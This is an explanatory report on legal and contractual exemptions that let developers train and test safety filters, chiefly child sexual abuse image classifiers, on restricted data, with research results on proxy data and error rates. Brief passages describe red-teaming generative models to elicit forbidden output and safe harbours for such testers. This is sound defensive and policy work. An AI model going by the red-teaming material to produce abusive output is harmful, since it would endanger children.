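# Legal and contractual exemptions for training AI safety filters on restricted data

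## What are these carve-outs, and why do safety filters need them?

A safety filter is software that detects or blocks content a platform or an AI company does not want to carry or produce, such as sexual images of children, weapons instructions, or private text that a language model has memorised. Many of these filters are classifiers, which are models that developers train on labelled examples to identify whether new content belongs to a category. The examples are often hard to get. Criminal law, privacy law, copyright, secrecy rules, a contract or a person's refusal may limit who can hold, copy or use them, and data limited in this way is called restricted data. A carve-out is an exception that lets named people use restricted data for a named purpose, such as building the filter.

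Child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which US statutes still call "child pornography") is the clearest case. To catch abuse images that nobody has reported before, a photo-sharing platform would ordinarily collect thousands of examples and train a classifier on them. Under the U.S. Code (2022), knowingly possessing even one such image carries up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the child was under twelve. In England and Wales, the *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes it an offence to "make" an indecent image of a child. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding* with police chiefs (2022) explains that downloading or copying a file counts as making it. Training software constantly copies files to servers, resizes them and backs them up, and each deliberate copy is potentially an offence.

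US law also requires the platform to report any abuse images it knows of, but not to search for them. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) raised the maximum fine to $1 million for the largest platforms if they repeatedly and wilfully fail to report.

### Hash matching and classifiers

Platforms can find many abuse images without collecting any, by using hash matching. An authorised body, usually the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the United Kingdom, first confirms that a file shows abuse. A program then turns the file into a short fingerprint called a hash. Platforms compute the hash of every upload and check it against a list of hashes they receive. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so platforms prefer perceptual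 hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture.

The lists are long and grow quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* records 317,101 images and videos added in that year. According to Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, about 90% of the imagery the company reports matches known material. That figure covers only what Google caught, so it does not show how much new material the company missed.

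A new photograph has no match on any hash list. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, give this as a reason for building classifiers at the Polish research institute NASK, and add that heavy editing can also prevent a hash from matching. In *Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, a Stanford lecture, Stamos (2026) raises the case of new images from children who have been groomed or coerced online. Missing these images matters because the children may still be in danger.

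A classifier can judge an image without already having a copy of it. To train one, developers run labelled pictures through a neural network, compare each output with the correct label, and adjust the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, those numbers encode patterns common to the whole category, and the network can score a picture that nobody has labelled. The score is an estimate and is sometimes wrong. Of the first four networks that Gutfeter and colleagues compared, the best correctly classified 89.57% of images as sexually explicit or not. The test was hard because about 44% of the "neutral" pictures contained nudity or soft erotica. A second model would still have to judge whether the person shown was a child.

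This is why platforms have people check what their classifiers flag. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes specialist reviewers who confirm these flags. Once confirmed, a new image can be added to the hash set, so that hash matching can catch later copies. Reviewers could hardly find these images themselves, since reports from online platforms contained 61.8 million images, videos and other files in 2025, according to NCMEC.

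### Four uses of restricted data

Training is the use people usually have in mind. It takes many examples, and developers have to keep them long enough to retrain the model when it fails.

Restricted data is also needed to measure a filter's errors. To know how many abuse images a filter misses, someone has to run it on abuse images that were not used to train it, even if it was built entirely from proxy data, meaning lawful material that stands in for the real thing. This was hard in the NASK project because only the staff of the institute's hotline may look at the illegal images. The researchers ran their models on an isolated server and received aggregate results. They could study mistakes on lawful photographs, where the model tended to react to beds and to food near people's mouths, but they could not look at the abuse images it had missed or check whether some labels were wrong, as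 they suspected.

A filter may also need a reference to match against, either the file itself or its fingerprint. Hash matching needs only the fingerprint, but someone must have held the file to compute that fingerprint.

The fourth use is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce forbidden output so that its developers can fix the weakness. Here the restricted data is an output, because a successful test may create an illegal image. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* says such testing includes checking whether a system can generate, transform or describe abusive content, and warns that the law limits what testers may generate directly.

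Permission for one of these uses does not carry over to the rest. Under the U.S. Code, NCMEC may give platforms hashes for the "sole and exclusive purpose" of stopping online child exploitation, but it may not include the pictures. A platform can therefore match files against NCMEC's collection but cannot train on it. The British arrangement permits more, but only for the IWF. The Crown Prosecution Service accepts that the IWF will keep images for up to two years, and its memorandum lists the purposes as training industry staff, computing hashes, and training the IWF's own classifiers. The list is open-ended, so it probably also covers measuring a classifier's errors. But a platform employee who views images on an IWF course gains no right to copy them for the platform's classifier.

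That list does not include red-teaming, which Parliament covered by giving ministers a separate power to authorise testers. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes this power. In the United States, Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports a Stanford recommendation that Congress create a safe harbour for red-teaming, which would protect anyone who meets set conditions from liability. The recommendation suggests that the existing protection for reporting abuse images does not already cover testers.

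### Where the restrictions come from

The most severe restriction is a criminal ban on possession, and abuse images are the standard example. Privacy law and consent requirements restrict more everyday material, such as conversations with a chatbot. A conversation in which someone describes suicidal thoughts would be useful for training a self-harm filter, but it is also sensitive health information, and the person may have refused to let the company train on it (some companies keep exceptions for safety work even then). Copyright applies when a filter has to stop a chatbot from reciting song lyrics, since the filter may need the lyrics, or fingerprints of them, to recognise the recitation. Secrecy and security rules cover material such as classified details of nuclear-weapon design, which a weapons filter should block but few filter engineers are allowed to read.

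These sources differ in who can lift the restriction. A music publisher can sell a licence, a chatbot user can let a company use a conversation, and a government can give an engineer security clearance. No private person can license a company to hold abuse images, so a carve-out for those has to come from the state. The restrictions also overlap, because an abuse image of an identifiable child is both contraband and personal data. A company with a defence to the criminal charge therefore still has to comply with privacy law.

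### The legal forms, and who has to prove what

A defence at trial protects a developer only after prosecutors have brought a charge, and the developer must then prove the facts that excuse the conduct. Under the *Protection of Children Act 1978*, people accused of making an image must prove that it was necessary for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings. For showing or distributing images, or holding them with a view to doing so, the test is a "legitimate reason", which looks easier to meet. A laboratory might have a good reason to pass images to a colleague and still fail to prove that every copy it made was necessary. The American defence to a possession charge is useless for training because it covers only people with fewer than three images who promptly destroy them or report them to the police.

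Conduct that is exempt from an offence was never criminal. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains both exemptions and defences. It creates an offence of making or possessing a tool for generating abuse images, in a section that was not yet in force when the Act became law. Crime investigators and members of the intelligence services get defences, which they have "to prove". An internet service provider that merely transmits such a tool, or hosts it unknowingly and removes it promptly on finding out, "does not commit an offence". The difference in wording suggests that the prosecution must show that the provider fell outside the exemption, but it may not settle the point, because English courts have sometimes made defendants prove an exception even when the statute did not expressly require it.

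A liability shield bars the case itself. The U.S. Code bars civil claims and criminal charges against a provider over how it performs its duties to report and preserve abuse images. Exceptions include intentional misconduct, malice and acting for an unrelated purpose. The provisions do not expressly assign the burden of proof. Most likely, the provider would have to prove that it was reporting or preserving, and the accuser would have to prove the misconduct. In 2024, the U.S. Congress added a shield for vendors that NCMEC hires and designates. Negligence alone is enough for a vendor to lose this shield, and vendors must encrypt the images, minimize the number of staff with access and undergo an independent security audit every year. Neither shield mentions training a classifier.

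A licence to named bodies gives permission in advance. Officers acting for British police chiefs or the National Crime Agency can authorise particular people or organisations in writing to handle abuse images. The holders should not face criminal investigation while they keep to the conditions, but they must show that they have the authority and have stayed within it.

The Crown Prosecution Service memorandum is an example of another form of carve-out, the prosecutor's assurance. It sets out when charges are unlikely but does not change the offence or the defence, so a defendant would still have to prove the defence at trial. Before any trial, the person has to satisfy investigators about their professional role, how quickly they reported the image, how they stored it and how many copies they made. The assurance is more reliable than its informal status suggests, because prosecutions under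 the 1978 Act need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who signed the memorandum.

Privacy law mostly works by permitting the use of personal data for particular purposes. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, any organisation that uses personal data, including a filter's developer, needs a lawful ground for doing so and must be able to demonstrate compliance from the start, even if nobody has complained.

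Contractual restrictions also apply. AI companies' terms of service generally prohibit prompts that elicit harmful output, which are the prompts red-teamers write. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) notes that companies can enforce these terms by closing accounts or taking legal action, and proposes that they commit to protecting good-faith safety research from both. In court, a company would have to prove the breach, and a researcher relying on such a commitment would have to show that the work met its conditions. But a company can close an account without going to court, so in practice the burden of persuasion often falls on the researcher. A company's commitment also cannot waive criminal law.

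### How wide to draw them

People who favour broader carve-outs can point to the NASK researchers, who could not inspect the images their own model got wrong. They can also cite *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025), in which Hanson, a British minister, argued for continuous testing because developers cannot otherwise tell when their safeguards fail. Time limits can also hinder testing. If the IWF has to delete images after two years, a later team may be unable to repeat an earlier test on the same set or tell whether a new classifier is better than the old one.

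One reason to keep these carve-outs narrow is that people could abuse them. The Crown Prosecution Service defends the burden on defendants as an obstacle to would-be abusers, and warns in its memorandum about people who appoint themselves investigators as a cover. Congress has found that every viewing of a child sexual abuse image violates the victim's privacy again, so even honest use harms the children pictured. With other kinds of restricted data, the concern is more commercial. A company might obtain data for a filter and then use it to train its general model to be more capable.

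## Can a detector be built without the restricted data?

The case for a broad exemption is weaker if lawful substitutes work almost as well as real abuse images. Researchers have tried adult pornography, file names, photographs of ordinary rooms, computer-generated scenes, and pairing a detector for children with a detector for nudity. They usually report recall, the share of illegal images a detector catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Plain accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other, so some teams use balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's success rates on each class.

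### Adult pornography

Adult pornography is mostly legal, easy to find and visually related to child sexual abuse images. Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020) tested Yahoo's adult-pornography classifier in *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection*, a paper that mostly compares processing speeds. They used 6,000 pictures from a research database of adult pornography, half of them pornographic. Even on these pictures the classifier was only 74% to 75% accurate, and despite the paper's title, they did not test it on any abuse images.

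A nudity detector called NuDetective has been tested on real abuse images. *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its score alongside the paper's own results on RCPD, a set of 2,138 images held by Brazil's Federal Police. The set contains 836 abuse images and 286 images of adult pornography, and the rest are harmless pictures with or without people. NuDetective caught 41.2% of the abuse images. Its accuracy was 57.4%, below the 61% a program would get by calling every image lawful. However, NuDetective dates from 2010, and newer networks recognise nudity far better.

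The Polish NASK study gives a cleaner comparison, because the researchers trained the same kind of network with and without the restricted images. Experts at the institute's hotline had labelled 7,688 images as sexual activity, sexual posing or neutral. A network trained on images from this collection reached 89.57% accuracy. When Gutfeter and colleagues trained it only on adult pornography and everyday photographs, accuracy on the hotline images fell to 70.99%. About 64% of those images were sexually explicit, so a program that always answered "explicit" would have come within seven points of that score. The network had learned something, since its score on a separate set of adult pornography rose from 74.47% to 79.41%, but this improvement did not extend to the hotline images.

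Some of that gap may come from the pornography dataset and be unrelated to children. Its images were taken from video, so many were nearly identical, and its definition of pornography was looser than the hotline's. A better collection of adult photographs might narrow the gap by a few points.

### File names and paths

A file's name and folder can reveal child sexual abuse material without anyone opening the file. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on 1.01 million file paths from 55,312 storage systems, supplied by the non-profit Project VIC International. The researchers kept all the paths from each storage system in either the training set or the test set, so the network could not score well merely by memorizing a suspect's folder names. Recall and precision were both about 94%. Offenders misspell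 names to avoid detection, so the researchers also replaced 15% of the characters at random, which cut recall by seven percentage points.

With this approach, developers don't have to hold the pictures, but somebody still had to classify the underlying files to produce the labels. The "illegal" class also covered more than CSAM. Of the about 293,000 paths in it, Project VIC had labelled only 34,000 as CSAM. Most of the others were labelled "Child Exploitive/Age Difficult", so the 94% does not measure recall for CSAM alone.

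*Short text classification approach to identify child sexual exploitation material* (Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2023) reports an even higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.988 out of 1. Its suspicious file names came from disks that Spanish police had seized, while the lawful names came from a reference library of software files. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to tell personal files from software, which is easier. The paper also cites another team's file-name classifier, which reached a recall of only 0.43 on different data. And the method can't help when a file has an uninformative name such as IMG_01.png, or when a platform renames everything its users upload.

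### Rooms, synthetic scenes and borrowed features

More recent work divides the problem into tasks that researchers can lawfully work on. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) calls these proxy tasks, meaning problems related to abuse detection, such as estimating age, for which public training data exist. Police officers had told researchers that abusers seldom photograph abuse in public places, so recognising the type of room became one such task.

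*Leveraging Self-Supervised Learning for Scene Classification in Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (Valois, Macedo and colleagues, 2024) describes a room classifier built with self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from unlabelled pictures. This network learned to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same photograph, and was then trained on labelled public photographs of eight kinds of place, including bedrooms and bathrooms. Its balanced accuracy was 71.6% on new public photographs, but only 36.7% when Federal Police officers ran it on 392 indoor images of abuse or suspected abuse.

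The model recognised 95% of the bathrooms but only 1% of the photographic studios, and it labelled 55% of the studio pictures as dressing rooms. The researchers suspect that dressing rooms were among the few places in the training photographs that often had people in them. Every abuse image has a person in it, so the model would have been more likely to label one as a dressing room.

They also tried adding computer-generated interiors to the unlabelled pictures. On average this made the classifier about three points worse, although the best-performing method gained slightly. They attribute the decline to a lack of variety, since many of the generated views came from the same few virtual rooms. The experiment shows little about synthetic images of people. British law also treats computer-generated abuse images as illegal, so developers cannot generate them as a substitute for real ones.

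Coelho and colleagues tried a method that needs few labelled examples. Their network turns each picture into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for five labelled examples of each category. The network is never trained on abuse images. With public photographs as the examples, its balanced accuracy at identifying the type of room in abuse images was 43.4%. With examples from the abuse collection, accuracy was 63.4%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the researchers interpret the difference as evidence that abuse images differ from public photographs.

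The same network did poorly at separating abuse from lawful images in RCPD. It caught 91% of the abuse images, but its overall accuracy was 65.4% on equal numbers of each kind, so it must also have flagged about 60% of the lawful ones. It also needed five real abuse images for comparison in every trial, so someone would still have to hold a little restricted data even though the method avoids training on it.

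The best recent result on RCPD comes from combining several proxy tasks. Ernesto and colleagues took seven existing models that respond to nudity, pose, objects, age and gender, skin tone, and two versions of scene type. They ran each image through all seven and collected the models' internal measurements. They then trained a small decision-tree model to weigh these measurements, and this step did require examples from real abuse images. Balanced accuracy was 90.0% in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly train on most of the data and test on the rest.

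On images the researchers set aside until the end, the chosen combination of models scored 87.0% and caught 84.0% of the abuse images. That test included only about 170 abuse images, so chance alone could move the 84.0% by five or six points either way. The abstract gives a higher figure, 91.9%, which was the best score among all the combinations they tried, measured on the same images they used to choose between them.

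The nudity model alone scored 90.5% when the team used it to choose between combinations. The make-up of RCPD, which has almost three abuse images for every image of adult pornography, probably explains most of that score. If the harmless pictures contain no nudity, a perfect nudity detector that ignored age would catch every abuse image and wrongly flag only the 286 pornographic ones, for a balanced accuracy of 89%. The same detector would be almost useless by itself on a platform where adult pornography is common and abuse images are rare.

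### Why "child" plus "sexual" is not enough

The natural way to build a detector without the restricted data is to pair a nudity detector with an age estimator. A developer trains one model on faces of known age and another on adult pornography and ordinary pictures, then flags an image when the first detects a minor and the second detects pornography. An earlier Brazilian system combined Yahoo's pornography classifier with an age estimator. According to figures that Ernesto and colleagues reproduce, it detected 64.6% of the abuse images in RCPD, and 68.6% of the images it flagged were abuse images.

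One problem is that the age estimator needs a face. About 10% of RCPD images show none, and when a police officer examined how the newer system grouped the pictures, one group was mostly abuse images with missing or hard-to-detect faces. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), a study of attempts to remove children from the training data of image generators, also found that current detectors miss some of the children in a dataset. Even people have trouble judging the age of older teenagers. In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment in which paediatricians and other medical experts did no better than lay people at judging whether sexually mature girls and women in pornography were under 18.

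The nudity detector misses some sexual images and flags some neutral ones. In the Polish collection, 12% of the images of sexual activity showed no genitals or anal area, while 9% of the neutral images showed one or the other, including pictures of children in the bath and people on nudist beaches. Requiring both detectors to respond increases the misses. If each independently catches 90% of what it should, the pair catches 81%.

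Better detectors would fix those errors, but some failures would remain even if the age estimator and the nudity detector were both perfect. The pair would flag an innocent family photograph of a toddler in the bath because it shows a child and nudity. They would let through a picture of a clothed child in a sexualised pose, which may well be illegal, because it contains no nudity. Telling such pictures apart depends on the pose, where the camera is pointing, who else is present and sometimes which other pictures came with them. The age estimator learned from ordinary portraits and the nudity detector learned from adults, so neither training set contains examples of that difference. Adding more portraits or more adult pornography would not supply them.

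Trained people also find the judgement hard. Kloess and colleagues had four British police employees and a researcher sort images from one completed criminal case, and compared each pair of coders on 1,212 to 2,233 images. The coders often agreed, but disagreed considerably about which images were indecent and showed a child. In later discussions, the police employees said most of the difficulty came from the victim's stage of development and the ambiguous context of the picture. Analysts in *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation* (2021) did better, with moderate to good agreement on age and very good agreement on classifying images, so expert labels are usable but imperfect.

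RCPD cannot show how much context matters, because its labels follow the same rule as the paired detectors. Under that rule, an image counts as abuse if it shows a child aged up to 13 together with nudity or sexual activity. Flagging the bath photograph is therefore scored as correct, as is passing the image of the clothed child, and a picture of a 15-year-old does not count as abuse. The 64.6% and the 87.0% measure how well the systems apply this rule, and the systems would probably do worse against the legal definition.

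### Rare images and false alarms

All these tests also contain a far higher proportion of abuse than a real platform would. Abuse images make up 39% of RCPD. Suppose users upload 10 million images, of which 100 are illegal, and a classifier catches 99% of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That would be much better than any image classifier described above, but it would find 99 illegal images and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its flags would be right.

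In general, if *p* is the share of images that are illegal, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, false alarms make up most of the denominator, so precision is almost inversely proportional to *f*. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, reviewers see 20,000 innocent pictures, and about 0.5% of flags are correct. Lowering the rate to 0.01% cuts the innocent pictures to 1,000 and raises the share of correct flags to about 9%. A fall in recall from 99% to 90% hardly changes the workload, but nine more illegal images go unnoticed.

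The classifier with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would still be useful. A reviewer would look at 100,000 randomly chosen uploads to find one illegal image, but only about 100 flagged ones. But a platform cannot sensibly report or ban users based on such a flag, and it needs to know the false-alarm rate precisely to decide how many reviewers to hire.

A small test cannot measure a low false-alarm rate precisely. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms on 1,000 lawful images, and one with a rate of 0.2% has a 14% chance, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them. Developers would need to test about 3,000 lawful images without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Lawful images are easy to get, so collecting that many is not a major obstacle.

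Choosing the right lawful images is harder. When Pereira and colleagues tested their file-path classifier on harmless paths from the web, it wrongly flagged 3% of Windows paths and 24% of Linux paths at the same setting. Among 10 million harmless files, those rates would produce 300,000 and 2.4 million false alarms. A stricter setting lowered the rates to 0.5% and 2%, but it also catches fewer illegal files. The researchers thought it reasonable to expect good recall at the stricter setting but did not report a measurement.

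The final test by Ernesto and colleagues implies that their system wrongly flagged about 10% of lawful pictures. At that rate, 10 million lawful uploads would produce a million false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, because RCPD has unusually large shares of adult pornography and pictures of children.

Measuring recall, however, requires images already known to be illegal. In the example, a single illegal image is left among almost 10 million unflagged ones, and no realistic amount of spot-checking would find it. The set of known images also has to be fairly large, because a classifier that catches 99 out of 100 test images could have a true recall anywhere from about 95% to almost 100%.

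*Computer vision-based CSAM screening* describes a pipeline that combines face detection with two other proxy signals. The study had no real abuse images, so it could report only the pipeline's speed and false alarms. The paper calls for more validation before the pipeline is used in practice.

### Data for training and data for evaluation

The evidence that developers need real images for training is substantial but not conclusive. It rests mainly on the 19-point drop in the Polish study, some unknown part of which comes from differences between the adult and hotline collections. The Brazilian results also support it, since the pair of detectors trained on public data caught 64.6% of abuse images, while the later system, whose final stage was trained on real ones, caught 84.0%. But the later system also used more and newer component models, so its advantage may not come from the real images.

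These experiments also suggest that a small amount of real data can help a lot. The final stage of the newer system learned only from numerical measurements of fewer than 1,800 images, about 700 of them abusive. Even so, Ernesto and colleagues do not distribute that stage, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model. They think someone could build a version without any abuse images, but they have not done it. They also worry that offenders would use a freely available detector to find more material.

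The evidence is stronger for evaluation. Recall is impossible to measure without real examples, and the experiments show that scores on lawful data are a poor guide to it. Three teams tested the same or closely related models on both kinds of data:

| Study | Task | Score on lawful test images | Score on restricted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutfeter and colleagues, substitutes only | Sexually explicit or not | 79.4% | 71.0% |
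| Valois and colleagues | Type of room | 71.6% | 36.7% |
| Coelho and colleagues, public examples | Type of room | 69.3% | 43.4% |

Valois and colleagues tried to anticipate this problem by testing their model on 80 lawful photographs, chosen to look unlike the training data, before sending it to the police. The model got 77.5% right, which gave almost no warning of how badly it would do on the real images. Coelho and colleagues therefore discourage researchers from evaluating on proxy tasks alone.

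Even a method designed to avoid illegal material can need it for testing. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to tell whether someone has adapted an image generator to produce abuse images, without making it produce any. Its developers never held abuse images or the adapted models, and they screened their adult training pictures with a detector from the non-profit Thorn. To test the method on models that people had adapted for abuse, they had to rely on authorised organisations that could lawfully hold those models.

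An exemption for evaluation can be narrower than one for training. Developers can send their software to whoever holds the images and get back only the scores, as in the NASK project, although they then cannot see why a model fails. Coelho and colleagues had their police partner run the experiments on abuse images only once, using the model that had done best on public data, partly to spare officers further exposure.

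### Results that outsiders cannot check

Almost none of these results can be replicated in the ordinary way. The Polish images are on the hotline's server, and the Brazilian ones stay with the Federal Police. The 2023 file-name study depends on disks that Spanish police seized. Ernesto and colleagues list three other teams that report accuracies of 93.1%, 92.7% and 88% on their own datasets, and note that these figures can't be compared with each other or with Ernesto and colleagues' own results. The three Brazilian studies also share several researchers and the same police partner, so they are not fully independent.

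Closed data can also make it harder to see which groups a detector performs poorly on. In the Polish collection, 45% of the people experts marked in the images were girls and only 3% were boys, so a good overall score could conceal poor performance on boys. Most people in RCPD have lighter skin, which does not match the victims of child sexual abuse in Brazil. *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets*, a systematic review of the data used in this field, concludes that researchers concentrate on model performance and neglect diversity and documentation.

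Some of this can be fixed without releasing any images. *Seeing without Looking*, by Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, gives other researchers a summary of RCPD's contents, produced with automatic tools. Ernesto and colleagues have published their code and given the police a fixed division of RCPD into training and test images, so later teams can compare their systems on equal terms. Those teams will still need the Federal Police to run the test for them.

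## Who may train a detector on child sexual abuse images?

Brazil's Federal Police can test other people's detectors because they already hold abuse images as evidence. A company or university that wants to train on such images needs a law that lets it hold them, and no American statute clearly does so. British law has a defence that might cover the work, though a developer would have to prove it at trial. Canada, Australia and Germany define their exemptions differently.

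### The American ban

Acquiring a training set can carry a heavier penalty than possessing one. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who knowingly receives or distributes abuse images faces five to twenty years in prison. If one laboratory sends a collection to another, the sender has distributed it and the recipient has received it. The defence for people with fewer than three images applies only to charges of possessing or viewing them.

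The American statute is more lenient than the English one about copying. It prohibits reproducing abuse images only when the copies are for distribution, so a company that backed up its own files would not commit a new offence with each backup, though it would still possess all the copies.

A scientific purpose does not excuse possessing child sexual abuse images. Riana Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, describes knowing possession as "tantamount to a strict liability offense". Pfefferkorn contrasts this with obscenity, where the Supreme Court's test includes whether a work has serious scientific value. In 1982 the Court rejected that test for abuse images of real children, because an image's value has no bearing on the harm to the child. Prosecutors do have to prove knowledge, which protects a company that unknowingly downloads an abuse image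 but not one that deliberately collects them.

Training on borderline images is legally risky too. A detector that combines nudity detection with age estimation misses clothed children in sexualised poses, so a developer would want such pictures for training. But some of these pictures are also illegal, because Congress declared in 1994 that an "exhibition" of a child's genitals or pubic area need not involve nudity.

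Training a detector on computer-generated images instead of real ones may still carry legal risk in the United States, although American law is more tolerant of such images than British law. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on pictures that only appear to show minors, and Pfefferkorn concludes that a wholly virtual image is probably protected speech unless it is obscene. The protection does not extend to a picture of an identifiable child, and Pfefferkorn argues that Congress may also ban images from a generator whose training data included real abuse. A developer would therefore need to know what the generator was trained on. That is hard to establish, because Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 entries that were probably abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many leading image generators. A detector also needs sexually explicit examples, so many of the synthetic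 images might be obscene, though the developer could argue in an obscenity case that they had scientific value.

### Images a platform has already reported

Platforms lawfully hold some abuse images because they have to report them. The U.S. Code's *Reporting Requirements of Providers* covers, roughly, companies that carry people's messages or store their files. A provider that reports an image to NCMEC's CyberTipline must keep it for a year, along with any reasonably accessible files that give context. In 2024, the U.S. Congress extended this period from 90 days and also allowed providers to keep the material longer if they do so to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation.

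This permission for longer storage is the best argument that a provider may train on its own reports. Its stated purpose is broader than helping the police with a particular case. A classifier that finds new abuse images directly serves that purpose, and storing the reports would not prevent any abuse if nobody could use them.

But the longer period may be meant only to keep platforms from deleting evidence before investigators reach a report, which can take months. The provision permits only preservation and doesn't mention analysis or training. Providers must limit employees' access to what is necessary to meet the preservation requirements, and none of those requirements involves building a classifier. Even if training software can run without any employee opening a picture, someone would have to check the labels and study the errors.

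The liability shield has a similar gap. The U.S. Code's *Limited Liability for the Reporting, Storage, and Handling of Certain Visual Depictions* covers only a provider's "reporting or preservation responsibilities". A classifier that finds more images to report is clearly related to reporting, so a provider might well avoid the exception for acting with an unrelated purpose. But it would still have to show that training was part of reporting or preserving, which is difficult because federal law expressly does not require providers to search for abuse.

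Providers must also permanently destroy an image if the police ask them to. The statute does not address what happens to a classifier already trained on the image.

The rules on sharing are clearer. A provider may share the images it reports only with law enforcement or NCMEC, or as legal process requires. It cannot pass them to a university or a specialist developer, and two platforms cannot pool their collections. So even if the law permits training on reported images, each company could train only on its own, which would favour the largest platforms.

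NCMEC cannot supply the pictures either. Besides hashes, the U.S. Code's *Use to Combat Child Pornography of Technical Elements Relating to Reports Made* lets it share "other unique identifiers" and further details that help a provider stop abuse. These might conceivably include the numerical descriptions that neural networks produce for each image. The best Brazilian system trained its final stage on such descriptions, so NCMEC could in principle compute them and share them with platforms for training. This reading is speculative, since two similar pictures can have almost the same description, which is therefore not obviously a "unique identifier". Someone might also be able to reconstruct a rough version of the picture from its description.

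None of these provisions clearly permits training. A platform that trains on its own reports has an arguable case, but a university laboratory or a start-up without a platform has almost no case.

### How Thorn trained its classifier

Reported images have been used for training. Thorn (2024), an American non-profit, announced that its classifier was "trained in part using trusted data from the NCMEC CyberTipline". It did not name a contract or legal basis for using the data.

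NCMEC may disclose what it receives in reports only to law enforcement, to providers in the limited form just described, or in response to legal process. Simply giving the images to Thorn would be hard to reconcile with the statute. The images may have stayed on NCMEC's systems, with Thorn working there as NCMEC's agent. The U.S. Code's *Limited Liability for NCMEC* (2023) gives NCMEC its own liability protection, which also covers its staff and agents.

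Another possibility is that NCMEC hired Thorn as a vendor. The vendor shield dates only from May 2024, but it covers any claim or charge filed after that, so it could protect earlier work. It would apply only if NCMEC had designated Thorn as a vendor and the work supported NCMEC's statutory duties. Under either arrangement, a competitor would also need NCMEC's agreement, so NCMEC would in practice decide who can build these classifiers.

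Thorn had other partners besides NCMEC. In Safe Online's *AI CSAM Classifier*, a Thorn executive credits Safe Online with supporting the classifier's development. Thorn later worked with INTERPOL's DevOps community to build models that label the context of an image. The labels follow a common scheme that INHOPE, the international network of hotlines, developed with its partners.

Most published performance figures describe how much people use Thorn's products. According to *Technical Innovation* (2025), Thorn's software processed 112.3 billion images and videos in 2024 and helped customers identify 4,162,256 files of suspected abuse material. That total combines hash matches with classifier flags, so it does not show how many new images the classifier found. Thorn also reports that one classifier flag at the photo site Flickr led to 2,000 previously unknown images and the rescue of a child.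 The case shows how valuable a single correct flag can be, but it gives no error rate.

A news report, *EU-backed surveillance software for detecting child abuse has serious flaws, manufacturer admits* (2024), gives error rates from tests that the European Commission had cited. At a setting where 99.9% of the classifier's flags were correct (its precision), it caught 80% of the abuse images (its recall). These are the vendor's own figures, and the precision would probably be much lower on a real platform, where abuse images are rarer.

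The published 99.9% precision is of little use to a platform that does not know what share of the test images showed abuse. If half did, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the lawful ones. On a platform with 100 illegal images among 10 million uploads, it would then catch 80 and raise about 8,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. If a tenth of the test images showed abuse, the same published figures would imply about 890 false alarms on that platform, and about 8% of flags would be correct.

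Kris Shrishak, a critic quoted in the report, warned that Europeans could face tens of thousands of false positives a month even if only 0.1% of flags were wrong. At that error rate, there would have to be tens of millions of flags a month. That seems too many, because within months they would outnumber the files that platforms worldwide sent NCMEC in all of 2025. But Shrishak's total could still be right if a much larger share of the flags were wrong.

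Customer feedback could help Thorn measure and reduce these errors. Thorn's terms allow customers to use the classifier only to find abuse material and protect children on their platforms. The terms also let Thorn reuse the results. Since American providers cannot send Thorn the images they report, the feedback presumably consists of scores and reviewers' decisions. These would reveal false alarms, but not the abuse images the classifier missed.

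### Two bills in Congress

Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act on 22 July 2025. According to Cornyn's office in *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary practices for screening AI training data for known abuse images. Companies that followed them would get limited protection from liability, and the National Science Foundation would support research into better screening methods.

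The bill would reduce the legal risk a company takes on by searching its data for abuse images. A company that screens a scraped dataset and finds hundreds of these images then knows it has them, and has far too many to use the defence to possession. It would be in less danger if it had never looked, although a court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

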